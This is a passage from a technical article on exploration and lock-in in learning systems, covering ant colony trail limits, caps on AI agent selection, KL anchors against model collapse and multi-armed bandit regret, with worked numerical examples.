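With 100 cities and p_best = 0.05, p_dec is 0.05^(1/100), or about 0.970. The lower limit is then 0.0295/(49 × 0.970), or about 1/1,600, of the upper limit. An ant takes the favoured link 97% of the time at each city, but over 100 choices it departs from the best tour about three times on average, and only one ant in twenty rebuilds that tour exactly. A music app that picks one song per visitor would get much less variety from the same 97%, because each visitor has only a single 3% chance of getting a different song.

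The right lower limit also depends on how many options are open at each step. In the travelling salesman experiments, the ants usually chose among the 20 nearest cities. If about ten of these are open at a typical step, the same p_best requires a lower limit of about τmax/300. *Boosting Ant Colony Optimization via Solution Prediction and Machine Learning* (2020) uses a common shortcut that sets τmin to τmax/(2n), which is τmax/200 for 100 cities.

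### What the experiments found

Stützle and Hoos tested the lower limit on four standard problems, with 25 runs per setting and 2,500 tours per city in each run. The table shows how much longer the average result was than the shortest tour. A smaller p_best raises the lower limit and increases exploration.

| Cities | p_best = 0.0005 | p_best = 0.005 | p_best = 0.05 | p_best = 0.5 | No lower limit |
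|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.59% | 0.46% | 0.43% | 0.39% | 0.43% |
| 100 | 0.29% | 0.33% | 0.26% | 0.34% | 0.43% |
| 198 | 1.55% | 1.22% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.70% |
| 318 | 0.80% | 0.64% | 0.75% | 0.94% | 1.43% |

On the three larger problems, every lower limit they tested improved the average, and on the largest the best one cut the excess by more than half. On the 51-city problem, the two highest limits did worse than no limit, so their figures don't support their statement that a lower limit always improved the average. The exact value mattered less than having a limit, at least over this thousandfold range of p_best.

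The choice of which tour to reward mattered more. In the table, the best ant of each round makes the deposit, so the rewarded tour changes. When the researchers always rewarded the best tour so far, the excess on the 318-city problem rose from 1.43% to 6.02% without a lower limit, and from 0.75% to 2.08% with one. The lower limit therefore helped more when reinforcement was more one-sided, but it didn't make up for always rewarding the best tour so far.

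Starting values also matter. MAX–MIN Ant System starts every trail at τmax, so after one round the rewarded links are only about 1.02 times as strong as the others. If the trails start at τmin, the researchers calculate that the first deposit makes a link about 6.4 times as strong, so chance early choices can determine much of what follows. Starting at τmin raised the average excess from 0.75% to 1.68% on the 318-city problem but made almost no difference on the 51-city problem.

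Stützle and Hoos varied the persistence ρ between 0.7 and 0.99 on problems with 100 and 198 cities. Low persistence gave better tours early in the run, but high persistence gave better tours by the end. The time a link takes to decay explains this trade-off. With the limits from the 100-city example, a link that gets no reinforcement falls from τmax to τmin in 21 rounds at ρ = 0.7, 366 at 0.98 and 735 at 0.99. With 100 ants per round, that is about 2,100 tours at ρ = 0.7 and 36,600 at 0.98. Faster decay suits a user who needs an answer quickly, even though it discards some options on little evidence.

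### Why a lower limit may not be enough

A positive lower limit means that, given unlimited time, the algorithm will almost certainly build the shortest tour at some point. This guarantee helps little in a run of ordinary length, because the limit keeps each single option possible but a better solution may need several changes that help only in combination. In the 100-city example, an ant has about a 1 in 1,660 chance of choosing a particular unfavoured link at each step. If an improvement needs three such links in the same tour, an ant will choose exactly those three about once in 80 billion tours, and the experiments allowed 250,000.

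When Stützle and Hoos added a local search that improves each ant's tour, the algorithm sometimes got stuck at good tours that it could improve only by restructuring them heavily. They therefore made the program reset all trails to τmax once the trails on almost every link outside the best tour had sunk close to τmin (tracked with a measure called the average branching factor) and 50 rounds had passed without improvement. The program then rewarded the best tour since the reset instead of the best overall. This cut the average excess from 0.10% to 0.03% on a 1,173-city problem but raised it from 0.10% to 0.25% on a 1,577-city problem.

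A gentler alternative moves every trail part of the way towards τmax. If the program moves them halfway, a ratio of 1,600 to 1 becomes about 2 to 1. The links stay in the same order, so the algorithm keeps some of what it has learned.

The recommended limits also fail when the exponent α is above 1. Matthews (2008), in *Improved Lower Limits for Pheromone Trails in Ant Colony Optimization*, found that stagnation still occurs, both in MAX–MIN Ant System and in a related algorithm whose limits are implicit. This happens because the derivation of τmin compares the trails themselves, but the ants choose by the trails raised to the power α. With α = 2, a τmin/τmax ratio of 1/1,600 becomes about 1/2.6 million. In the 100-city example, 99.8% of ants would then rebuild the best tour, instead of the 5% the designer asked for.

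The remedy is to set the lower limit from the quantity that the ants actually use. If we repeat the derivation with the exponent in place, we get

τmin = τmax × [(1 − p_dec) / ((n/2 − 1)p_dec)]^(1/α).

For α = 2 this raises the limit from 1/1,600 of τmax to 1/40. How well a cap on stored scores works depends on the rule that turns scores into choices. Matthews reports that better estimates of the lower limit help avoid stagnation and improve results when α is above 1, and suggests a similar rule for other algorithms that choose in proportion to exponentiated values.

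A corrected limit keeps the ants exploring, but it doesn't make the loop favour the better option. Meyer's *Convergence Control in ACO* analyses the simplest case, two paths of different lengths, by following average trail strengths instead of individual ants. For α below 1, the traffic settles at a fixed split that favours the shorter path. At α = 1, it all moves to the shorter path. Above 1, either path can end up with all the traffic, much as a worse option can win permanently in an urn with p above 1. If one path is twice as long as the other and α = 2, the shorter one loses whenever it starts with less than a fifth of the traffic.

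Values of α below 1 preserve variety, but they leave many ants on inferior tours. Meyer therefore started α at 0.3 and raised it by 0.1 every 50 rounds until it reached 1. He tested this schedule on random 20-city problems that he chose because Ant System with α = 1 usually failed to solve them. The schedule reliably found the shortest tour within 400 rounds, but a test on problems chosen this way doesn't show that it is better in general.

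*PhGPO* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends trail limits to language models, training agents to complete long tasks by calling one software tool after another. Successful sequences strengthen the trail between each tool and the next, old trails evaporate, and the program keeps every trail between τmin and τmax to prevent "excessive concentration". The agent considers only the tools that the model ranks highest, and chooses among them in proportion to the model's own probability times the trail strength raised to a power. A tool below that cut-off cannot be chosen, whatever its trail strength, so the lower limit guarantees much less exploration than it does for ants.

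### Capping the share of an AI agent

A cap can also apply directly to the probabilities a system uses to choose. In *Selection as Power*, De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) apply this idea to a system that assigns each task to one of several AI agents, because they are concerned about the authority such a selector acquires. Their earlier *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) defines selection power as an agent's sole control over which options reach the decision, including the ability to leave out acceptable ones. A human who approves every final action may still have little influence if the system never shows the alternatives.

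At each step the system receives a task x, chooses an agent A, and gets a reward r of +1 if the agent's output is correct and −1 if it is wrong. It then updates its selection parameters θ:

new θ = Π_C(θ + α r ∇log π(A | x)).

Here π(A | x) is the probability of choosing agent A for task x, and α is now the learning rate. The gradient term ∇log π points in the direction that makes the same choice more likely, so a success reinforces the choice and a failure weakens it. C is the set of allowed parameter values, and the projection Π_C moves any result outside C to the nearest allowed one. If one agent's share is capped at 95% and an update would raise it to 97%, the projection brings it back to 95%. The same update and projection apply to a second set of parameters, which controls how the system filters the candidates.

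The loop can favour an agent just because the system chose it early. An agent that is right 60% of the time gains on average whenever it gets a task, even if another would have been right 80% of the time. The projection limits this bias but doesn't remove it. Fixed external rules determine the initial list of candidates and give every admissible agent some chance of appearing on it, so that learning doesn't narrow the choice at that earlier stage.

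De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz simulated seven agents over 250 steps in three settings: fraud detection, payment system monitoring, and quarterly business reviews. They measured concentration as the highest average selection probability among the agents. "Governance debt" is the fraction of steps that trigger a safeguard because an update hit a limit. The table gives their results at a learning rate of 0.05, the higher of the two they used, with mean rewards converted into percentages of correct answers.

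| Setting | Final concentration, no projection | Final concentration, projection | Correct, no projection | Correct, projection | Governance debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 1.000 | 0.942 | 68.1% | 67.9% | 0.004 |
| Payments monitoring | 0.985 | 0.950 | 68.7% | 68.6% | 0.188 |
| Business reviews | 0.442 | 0.442 | 64.2% | 64.2% | 0 |

In payments monitoring, the system hit a limit in about 47 of the 250 steps, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, or about half a correct answer per run. It never hit a limit in the business reviews, so the two versions behaved identically there.

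The gain in diversity was small too. At a concentration of 0.95, the other six agents share 5% of tasks, or about two each in 250 steps, which is far too few to judge them by. The paper doesn't state the limit on concentration, though the figure of 0.950 suggests it was 95%. The experiments also used a minimum exploration probability of 0.1, but this evidently didn't send a tenth of all tasks to other agents, since the leader's share ended above 94% in two of the settings.

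The fraud result is harder to interpret. A governance debt of 0.004 means that one update in 250 was clipped, yet average concentration over the whole run was 0.669 with projection and 0.742 without. One clipped update seems too few to explain that gap. Other constraints, or chance differences between runs, may have contributed.

A comparison system that always picked the agents with the highest fixed scores, without learning, did better than both learning versions in every setting. It was correct 71.1% of the time in fraud detection and 71.8% in payments monitoring. Its measured concentration stayed below 0.27, even though one agent received a large share of the tasks from early on. So a limit on this measure can miss dominance that comes from the selection rule rather than from learning.

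Even so, a 95% cap may help recovery more than the figures suggest. In a softmax policy, a failure lowers the chosen agent's score by an amount proportional to one minus its probability, so each failure at 95% has fifty times the effect it has at 99.9%. A capped system should be able to abandon a leader that starts to fail, while an uncapped one may hardly react. The experiments didn't test this, because the mix of tasks never changed. They also used synthetic rewards and an evaluator that was always right. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz acknowledge that a biased evaluator could concentrate selection on agents it overrates. A cap on share would still leave such an agent with most of the work.

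### What a cap costs when one option is best

Suppose the best agent is right 80% of the time and the others 60%. If a cap limits each agent to 95% of tasks, the system is right at most 79% of the time. The loss is the share of tasks that must go to other agents times the difference in accuracy. Here that is 0.05 × 20 = 1 percentage point, or about 100 fewer correct answers over 10,000 tasks. The loss doesn't shrink as the system becomes more certain which agent is best.

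In exchange for those lost correct answers, the system responds faster to change. If the leader's accuracy then drops to 40%, each further task it handles yields 0.2 fewer correct answers on average than switching would. The cap makes up for its losses if it brings the switch forward by at least 500 tasks. If conditions change only once in a million tasks, it would have to bring the switch forward by 50,000. A designer who expects stable conditions should therefore choose a looser cap or none.

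Sometimes concentrating on one option is the right choice. *RouterWorld* (2026) tests routers, programs that decide which language model should handle a request. On tasks with many steps, several routers ended up sending everything to the strongest model. *RouterWorld* calls this "rational given the reward structure", because the strongest planner made the fewest errors and caused the least total delay. Sending some requests to weaker models at random would have made the results worse. But the routers fell well short of an oracle that picks the best model for each task. To close that gap, a router has to learn which tasks suit which model, and a cap doesn't provide that information.

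The calculation changes if agents improve with use. *CERA-MoA* (2026) trains a router together with the language-model agents it chooses among. Without exploration bonuses, the router sent the vast majority of queries to one agent, and the two others got almost no training. This version scored 57.1 and 63.9 on two performance measures, against 63.1 and 72.3 for a version that sent every query to exactly three agents. The favoured agent may well have been the best by then, but partly because the others had been trained so little. As with Arthur's technologies, an option's present quality understates how good it could become with more use, so today's difference in accuracy overstates the loss from a cap.

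Designers can avoid some bad choices by limiting average use instead of each decision. *RouteWeaver* (2026) trains a router that chooses among several modes of answering. Early in training, an outside rule assigns the modes so that each gets practice, and the router takes over gradually. A one-sided penalty, based on each mode's average score over a batch of queries, then discourages the router from neglecting any mode. If one mode suits 60% of the queries and another suits 40%, the router can choose with near certainty on every query while both modes stay in regular use. A cap on each decision would force it to send some queries to a mode that is probably wrong for them.

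## Can a fixed reference stop early successes from taking over?

A lower limit on trail strength treats every option alike. That works for the links between a hundred cities, but not for a language model, which can write more sentences than anyone could list, nearly all of them nonsense. An anchor instead gives each option its own lower limit, proportional to its probability in a fixed reference, often the model as it was before the current training began. The original training data can serve a similar purpose.

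### A model of the retraining loop

*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses AI systems that search for new knowledge and learn from what they find. Suppose such a system looks for mathematical proofs. In each round it generates N candidates, and a verifier accepts or rejects each one. The system adds the accepted candidates to an archive and retrains on it, which changes what it generates next. AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs, follows this pattern with a mechanical proof checker as its verifier.

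*NOVA* treats retraining as a choice among probability distributions. If Q_t is the policy in round t, the next policy is the distribution Q that maximises

η E_Q[s_t] − KL(Q‖Q_t) − λ KL(Q‖B).

The score s_t(x) is the credit that candidate x gets from the archive, for example 1 if the archive contains it and 0 if not. E_Q[s_t] is the average score of candidates drawn from Q, and η sets the strength of reinforcement. The second term penalises large changes within one round. The third term, the anchor, penalises distance from a fixed base distribution B with strength λ.

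At the maximum, a small shift of probability from one candidate to another gains nothing. This gives, for every candidate x,

(1 + λ) log Q(x) = log Q_t(x) + λ log B(x) + η s_t(x) + constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting the equation for one candidate from the equation for another removes the constant and leaves the log-odds gap between them.

Without an anchor, λ is zero, and

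new gap = old gap + η × (difference in score).

Suppose proof i is in the archive, proof k is not, and η = 1. The gap then grows by 1 in every round, so after ten rounds the odds of i against k are 22,000 times what they were. If the system finds k, both proofs score 1 and the gap stops growing, but it doesn't shrink.

With an anchor, it helps to measure the excess gap, which is the log-odds gap minus the gap that B already has. The same subtraction gives

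new excess = (old excess + η × difference in score) / (1 + λ).

This is the linear loop again, with a gain of 1/(1 + λ). The gain is below 1 for any λ above zero, so a constant difference in score produces an excess that settles at η/λ times that difference. If the system later finds k, the difference disappears and the excess shrinks towards zero.

### What the anchor guarantees

The central theorem of *NOVA* covers both the anchored and unanchored cases. In the unanchored case, suppose i's score exceeds k's by at least Δ in every round before k is discovered. Then k's probability relative to i's falls by a factor of at least e^(ηΔ) per round. The probabilities of k therefore have a finite sum over all rounds, which keeps the product of the chances of missing k in each round above zero. So k can stay undiscovered forever, even though the system could have generated it at the start.

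Suppose η = Δ = 1, the system generates ten candidates per round, and the accepted proof starts out a hundred times as likely as k, the undiscovered one. Multiplying the factors gives at least an 85% chance that the system never generates k. With a hundred candidates per round, the chance is still at least 20%. Extra candidates help mainly in the first few rounds, before k becomes very unlikely.

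For the anchored case, let L be the largest difference in score between any two candidates in any round, and C₀ the largest excess gap at the start. The largest excess gap in each round is at most the previous one plus ηL, all divided by 1 + λ. It therefore never exceeds

C = max(C₀, ηL/λ).

Q_t and B each add up to 1, so Q_t can't be above B everywhere or below it everywhere. It follows that every candidate satisfies

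e^(−C) B(x) ≤ Q_t(x) ≤ e^C B(x).

The table assumes η = L = 1 and a system that starts close enough to B for the second term to govern C. The last column gives the average number of candidates the system must generate before an option with a base probability of one in a million appears, if that option's probability is at its lower limit.

| λ | C | Lower limit, relative to B | Upper limit, relative to B | Candidates needed |
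|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | e^−10, about 1/22,000 | 22,000 times | 22 billion |
| 0.5 | 2 | e^−2, about 1/7.4 | 7.4 times | 7.4 million |
| 1 | 1 | e^−1, about 1/2.7 | 2.7 times | 2.7 million |

The lower limit is a worst case. If the archive stops changing, the policy settles at a distribution proportional to B(x) e^((η/λ)s(x)). When the archived proofs together have 1% of the base probability, an undiscovered proof keeps 94% of its base probability at λ = 0.5 and about 0.45% at λ = 0.1. Its probability comes near the lower limit only when the archive already covers almost everything that B would generate.

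Avestimehr and colleagues then prove that an anchored system eventually finds every valid option in a finite domain. The proof requires that B gives each option some probability, that the archive never loses anything, and that the verifier accepts valid candidates at some minimum rate and never accepts invalid ones. The last condition is demanding, because an anchor doesn't remove a false proof once it enters the archive.

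"Eventually" may also be far too late. Suppose the valid options follow a Zipf law, where the j-th most likely option has probability proportional to j^(−α) and α is above 1. The number of candidates needed for D discoveries then grows like D^α, so if α = 2, ten times as many discoveries require about a hundred times as many candidates. Anchoring preserves this growth rate but does not improve it.

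This anchor also can't add options that the reference lacks. The update multiplies a power of Q_t by a power of B, so an option with zero probability in either one gets zero probability in the result. The music app's anchor averaged probabilities instead of multiplying them, so it would bring back even a song the app had dropped completely. To find anything outside both distributions, a system needs another source of candidates, such as random mutation or a human expert.

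The theorem also concerns distributions, while real training changes the weights of a neural network, so retraining on one proof alters the probabilities of many others. Trainers usually estimate the KL penalty from the model's own outputs, which seldom include the options the anchor is supposed to protect. A real system could therefore lose those options even though its measured KL divergence is modest.

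### Original data as an anchor

Generative models can learn from their own outputs without any verifier when those outputs end up in the next training set. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called the resulting damage model collapse. A model first loses the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. Later it converges to a distribution that looks little like the original, often with much less variety.

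Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose a model generates M samples from a distribution in which one item has a share of 1/M. There is about a 37% chance that the new dataset won't include that item. If it is missing, a model that copies the observed frequencies will never generate it again. When each generation learns only from the one before, items keep disappearing until one is left, and each item's chance of being the last one left equals its original share. The song urn with decay drifted to a similar outcome.

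Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next generation on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, rose from about 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, the deterioration was minor. But those models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original data.

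Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected to the assumption that new data replace old data, since the web mostly keeps what people have already published. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so even the "real" data came from a model. Test error rose from generation to generation when each synthetic dataset replaced the previous one, but stayed level or fell when the datasets accumulated. Because accumulation also gave the models more data, the researchers tried replacing everything with a larger synthetic dataset each generation. Performance still declined, though more slowly.

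They also worked out the contrast exactly for linear regression. Each round fits a linear model, uses it to label a new batch of data, and adds fresh noise to the labels. After n rounds with replacement, the expected error is n times that of the first model. With accumulation it is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times as large, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After a hundred rounds the two figures are 100 and 1.63. The i-th batch makes up 1/i of the pool when it arrives, so its noise moves the fit by only 1/i as much, and squaring gives 1/i².

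The process stabilises because each new batch counts for less than the last, even though the original data's share of the pool also shrinks towards zero. As in a Pólya urn, the level at which it settles is random and may differ from the true one. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) calculated the lasting error for a bell curve that a program repeatedly refits to its accumulated samples. On average, the variance ends up at 98% of its true value with 100 samples per round and at 84% with 10.

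Accumulating data also takes increasing amounts of compute, since every model trains on more data than the last. Kazdan and colleagues therefore kept all the data but trained each model on a random sample of fixed size. Across five kinds of task, the error was higher than with full accumulation but lower than when new data replaced the old, and it usually levelled off.

Average error can obscure the loss of less common features. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on celebrity faces, error rose slowly even when data accumulated. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the models seemed to have stopped producing details like glasses.

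### What later work has settled

A pool of web data also receives new human work, usually without reliable labels that separate it from generated material. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a model that repeatedly estimates a bell curve from the whole unlabelled pool. They found that the estimates converge to the truth if and only if a certain sum over all rounds is infinite. Each round adds to that sum the fraction of the new batch that is real, multiplied by the fraction of the pool that the batch makes up.

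With batches of equal size, a batch's share of the pool falls like 1/t, and those shares add up to infinity. Any constant fraction of real data, even 1%, is therefore enough. The fraction can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough, as 1/ln t does but 1/√t does not. With no new real data, the expected squared error of the estimated mean always stays between one and two times its initial value.

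Convergence speed depends heavily on the share of synthetic data. While less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error falls at the same rate as with purely real data, apart from a constant factor. Above half, the error falls more slowly. At 90% synthetic, halving it takes 32 times as much data, and at 99% it takes about 10^15 times as much, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. In a pool of a million samples, with 90 to 95% of each batch synthetic, labels that perfectly identified the real samples would increase the effective sample size about a thousandfold.

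Turgeman and Tirer also retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Image quality rose above its starting level with every training mix that included new real images, and never without them. But when the share of synthetic images was high, the improvement stopped after a while, which the theory doesn't predict. They suggest that their simple model and training method may be responsible.

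Keeping the old data matters in these results. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), each image model trains only on fresh real samples and samples from its immediate predecessor. With 10% fresh data, errors built up and the distribution spread out over the generations. In Turgeman and Tirer's theory, where earlier batches stay in the pool, 10% is enough to prevent this.

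But accumulation is not sufficient for every kind of model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) studied maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the model that gives the observed data the highest probability. If small changes in a model's parameters cause only small changes in its distribution, and some other standard conditions hold, every generation stays close to the truth even as the share of real data vanishes. The number of samples per round needs to grow only slightly with the number of rounds.

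Barzilai and Shamir then built a family of models without that smoothness. The real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the first model is almost right, but it puts a tiny probability on a distant region. In a fixed fraction of runs, at least one synthetic sample lands there. Because the family includes very narrow spikes, a single stray sample is enough to make the next fit put a tall spike on it and end up far from the truth, even though all the original data are still in the training set. They call the construction artificial and think that ordinary neural networks mostly satisfy their smoothness conditions, at least approximately.

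*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that seems to contradict all the reassuring results. It describes "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Barzilai and Shamir point out that this proof concerns a single round of training, in which some of the labels come from a faulty model. It shows that adding more data of the same mixture won't remove a fixed bias. Most of the accumulation results address only the separate question of whether errors compound over many rounds.

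Much of the remaining dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence against collapse because error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic versions are readily avoidable, but that the loss of rare data is a real threat. Several of them also worked on the accumulation papers, so they aren't neutral. Still, their distinction matters for exploration, because a model can keep a low average error while losing the unusual options.

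A moderate amount of synthetic data can also help when real data is scarce. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on different mixtures of real and synthetic examples. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding roughly 1,000 synthetic ones lowered the error on real data. With more real examples than that, adding synthetic ones almost always raised the error. Some purely real datasets did better than mixtures with ten times as many real examples. A designer with plenty of real data therefore has reason to limit how much synthetic data they add, even where collapse isn't a danger.

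### What a permanent anchor costs

The bound in *NOVA* limits increases in probability as well as decreases. Suppose the system finds an excellent proof technique that has a probability of one in a million under B. At λ = 0.5, the technique's probability can't exceed 7.4 in a million, however often it succeeds. At λ = 0.1, it could reach about 2%, but the guaranteed minimum for undiscovered options falls to 1/22,000 of their base probability. The same C sets both limits, so a designer can't raise the maximum without lowering the guaranteed minimum.

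Old data similarly slow a model's adaptation to change. If a model estimates an average from ten million documents and the true value then changes, it needs another ten million documents from after the change to move its estimate halfway to the new value. Turgeman and Tirer's guarantee assumes that the real distribution never changes.

Language-model training by reinforcement often has the same structure. The trainer maximises a reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, which leads to a policy proportional to the reference probability times e^(reward/β). This is the resting point of the *NOVA* model, with β equal to λ/η. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report on unusually long training runs, found that the KL term could come to dominate as the model moved away from its reference, which shrank the updates. The researchers therefore periodically replaced the reference with a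 recent snapshot of the model and restarted the optimiser, the part of the program that computes each update. They report that the model could then keep improving.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the effect of such resets in theory. If each stage of training runs to its optimum and the result becomes the next reference, the exponents add up, so k stages produce the same policy as one stage with β/k. For example, five stages at β = 0.5 are equivalent to one at β = 0.1. Resetting therefore seems to be an indirect way of weakening the anchor.

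The experiments only partly confirmed this. Resets and a smaller β gave equivalent scores from the reward model, the automated judge whose scores training is designed to raise, but resets gave a significantly higher true reward. The theory describes only the end points of training, so the path between them must also matter. A later section on language models discusses the likely reason.

*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), which trains models to reason in a new language, is less informative. Late in training, when the model has to reason almost entirely in that language, the method resets the reference and applies a KL penalty. Performance dropped substantially when the researchers removed both steps together, so we can't tell how much the reset contributed.

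Resets also weaken the guarantee against lock-in. In the *NOVA* model, each stage can add ηL/λ to C, the largest excess gap measured from the original reference. With η = L = 1 and λ = 0.5, ten stages raise C from 2 to 20, and the lower limit falls from 1/7.4 of the base probability to about two billionths of it. If the reference keeps moving, it limits how fast the policy changes but not how far. The unanchored version of the model still locks in, even though it penalises distance from the previous round's policy, which is a moving reference.

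A partial reset keeps C from growing without limit. Suppose the designer forms each new reference by multiplying the square roots of the current and original probabilities and rescaling. Half of the excess gap then carries over to the next stage, so C settles at 4. A fixed anchor of half the strength would eventually give the same result, so in theory the partial reset has no lasting advantage, but the experiments with full resets suggest that getting there in stages might again make a difference.

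Any reset also builds past accidents into the reference. If the snapshot has almost stopped producing a valid option, the new reference keeps that option rare. A designer can guard against this by comparing the snapshot with the original model before each reset and keeping the original to restore lost options.

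## How much deliberate exploration is enough, and what does it cost?

An anchor or a lower limit keeps options available regardless of how much the system already knows about them, but deliberate exploration can be more selective. Mathematicians study it as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In each round, a learner picks one option, sees whether it succeeds, and finds out nothing about the others.

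### A learner that never explores

Suppose song A pleases a listener with probability 0.5 and song B with probability 0.6. A greedy learner plays each song once, then always picks the one with the higher average. A succeeds and B fails with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which leaves A with an average of 1 and B with an average of 0. A's average will fall towards 0.5, but it can't reach 0 because it includes one success. The learner therefore never plays B again, even if every listener comes to hate A.

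With probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the opposite happens and the learner plays B forever, which is the right choice but rests on equally little evidence. So in half of all runs, two plays permanently determine which option the learner chooses. If the learner has stopped playing B, weighting the data by selection probability wouldn't help, because there are no further plays of B to weight.

The cost can be measured as regret, which is the number of successes a learner could expect from always picking the best option minus the number it gets. Each play of A adds 0.1 to the expected regret, so a run stuck on A loses about 100,000 successes in a million rounds. At least one run in five gets stuck this way, so the average loss is at least 20,000. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) concludes that greedy learners typically have some chance of permanent failure, and describes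 a start with one sample per option as the classic example.

### Three ways to explore

The simplest remedy, epsilon-greedy, picks at random in a fixed fraction of rounds. If that fraction is 10%, half of the random picks land on A, the worse option, which loses about 5,000 successes in a million rounds. After an unlucky start, the learner still plays B about once every 20 rounds, so it can correct its estimates. But it keeps losing successes at the same rate long after it has enough data to identify the better option.

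The exploration rate can instead shrink over time. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) show that if the rate in round t is C/t, regret grows only like ln T, where T is the total number of rounds. When the gap Δ between the best two options is small, their guarantee requires C to be at least 16K/Δ², where K is the number of options. For our two songs, that minimum is 3,200. With C set to 3,200, the learner picks purely at random for the first 3,200 rounds and loses about 1,080 successes to exploration over a million rounds. Setting C this way requires knowing the gap in advance, which a designer seldom does.

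Confidence-bound methods let the learner's uncertainty set the rate. In the version that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed, the learner picks the option with the highest value of

average so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t counts all plays so far and n counts the plays of that option. After the unlucky start, B scores 1.18 and A scores 2.18, so the learner plays A. Each further play shrinks A's bonus, while B's bonus grows with t. Even if A succeeds every time, by its fifth play it scores 1.85 against 1.89 for B, and B gets another chance.

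In the long run the two scores stay roughly level. After a million rounds, A's bonus has to make up for the gap of 0.1, which happens when A has been played about 2,500 times, losing about 250 successes. Cesa-Bianchi's *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* gives a much looser proven upper bound on lost successes of (8K/Δ) ln T + 5K, or about 2,200 here.

Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 paper on allocating medical treatments, uses random draws instead of a bonus. For each option, the learner keeps a probability distribution over its success rate. If all rates are equally likely at first, then s successes and f failures give a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution. In each round, the learner draws one rate from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. After the unlucky start, it picks B with probability 1/6. As data accumulate, the distributions narrow and the learner picks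 the worse option less and less often.

### The least regret a learner can achieve

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, found a limit that no generally reliable learner can beat. "Reliable" here means that regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the success rates are. For two options, such a learner's regret must eventually grow at least as fast as

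(Δ / KL) × ln T,

where KL is the KL divergence of B's outcomes from A's. In natural logarithms, for our songs,

KL = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204.

The limit is therefore (0.1/0.0204) ln T, or about 4.9 ln T. Over a million rounds, that is about 68 lost successes, from about 680 plays of A. The theorem describes what happens as T approaches infinity, so 68 is a guide, not a strict minimum.

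*Thompson Sampling* (2012) proved that Thompson sampling reaches this limit when every outcome is a success or a failure. KL-UCB, a refined confidence bound, does too, according to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023).

| Method | Expected lost successes in a million rounds |
|---|---|
| Greedy | at least 20,000 |
| Random exploration in 10% of rounds | about 5,000 |
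| Random exploration at a rate of 3,200/t | about 1,080 |
| Confidence bounds | about 250 |
| Lai and Robbins's limit, which Thompson sampling approaches | about 68 |

### Why exploration should shrink but not stop

The logarithm comes from the risk of rejecting an option by mistake. If A's true success rate were 0.6 or slightly more, the chance of seeing only 50% successes in n plays would fall roughly like e^(−0.0204n). A learner that stops testing A after n plays accepts that chance of a permanent error, and the loss from such an error grows with the length of the run, T. To keep the expected loss from growing, the chance must fall like 1/T, so n must grow like (ln T)/0.0204.

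Stopping exploration can work if the designer knows roughly how large the gap is and how long the system will run. Playing each song 1,000 times and then committing to the winner loses about 100 successes in a million rounds and almost never leads to the wrong choice. But if the success rates are 0.59 and 0.60, the worse song wins the same test in about a third of runs.

All of this assumes fixed success rates, but real demand changes. Li and colleagues give the example of umbrella sales in rainy seasons. After a million rounds, the confidence-bound learner plays A only about once every 3,400 rounds, while the learner with 10% random exploration plays it once every 20 rounds on average. The confidence-bound learner would therefore be slow to detect that A had become the better song.

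Yet constant exploration isn't enough if the learner never discounts old evidence. After a million rounds, that learner has played A about 50,000 times. If A's success rate now jumps to 0.8, its lifetime average passes 0.6 only after another 25,000 plays, or 500,000 rounds. If the learner averages over just the last 10,000 rounds, this takes about 3,300 rounds. In a changing world, a learner therefore needs a way to forget as well as a minimum rate of exploration, much as ant search combines evaporation with a lower limit. As with a cap, the faster response is worthwhile only if conditions change often enough.

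### When varied users make exploration unnecessary

A greedy learner sometimes needs no deliberate exploration because its users vary enough. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) studies learners that see a list of numbers X describing each user before choosing an option. The average reward of option i is X·β_i, a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights β_i. The greedy learner estimates the weights from past results and picks the option with the highest predicted reward.

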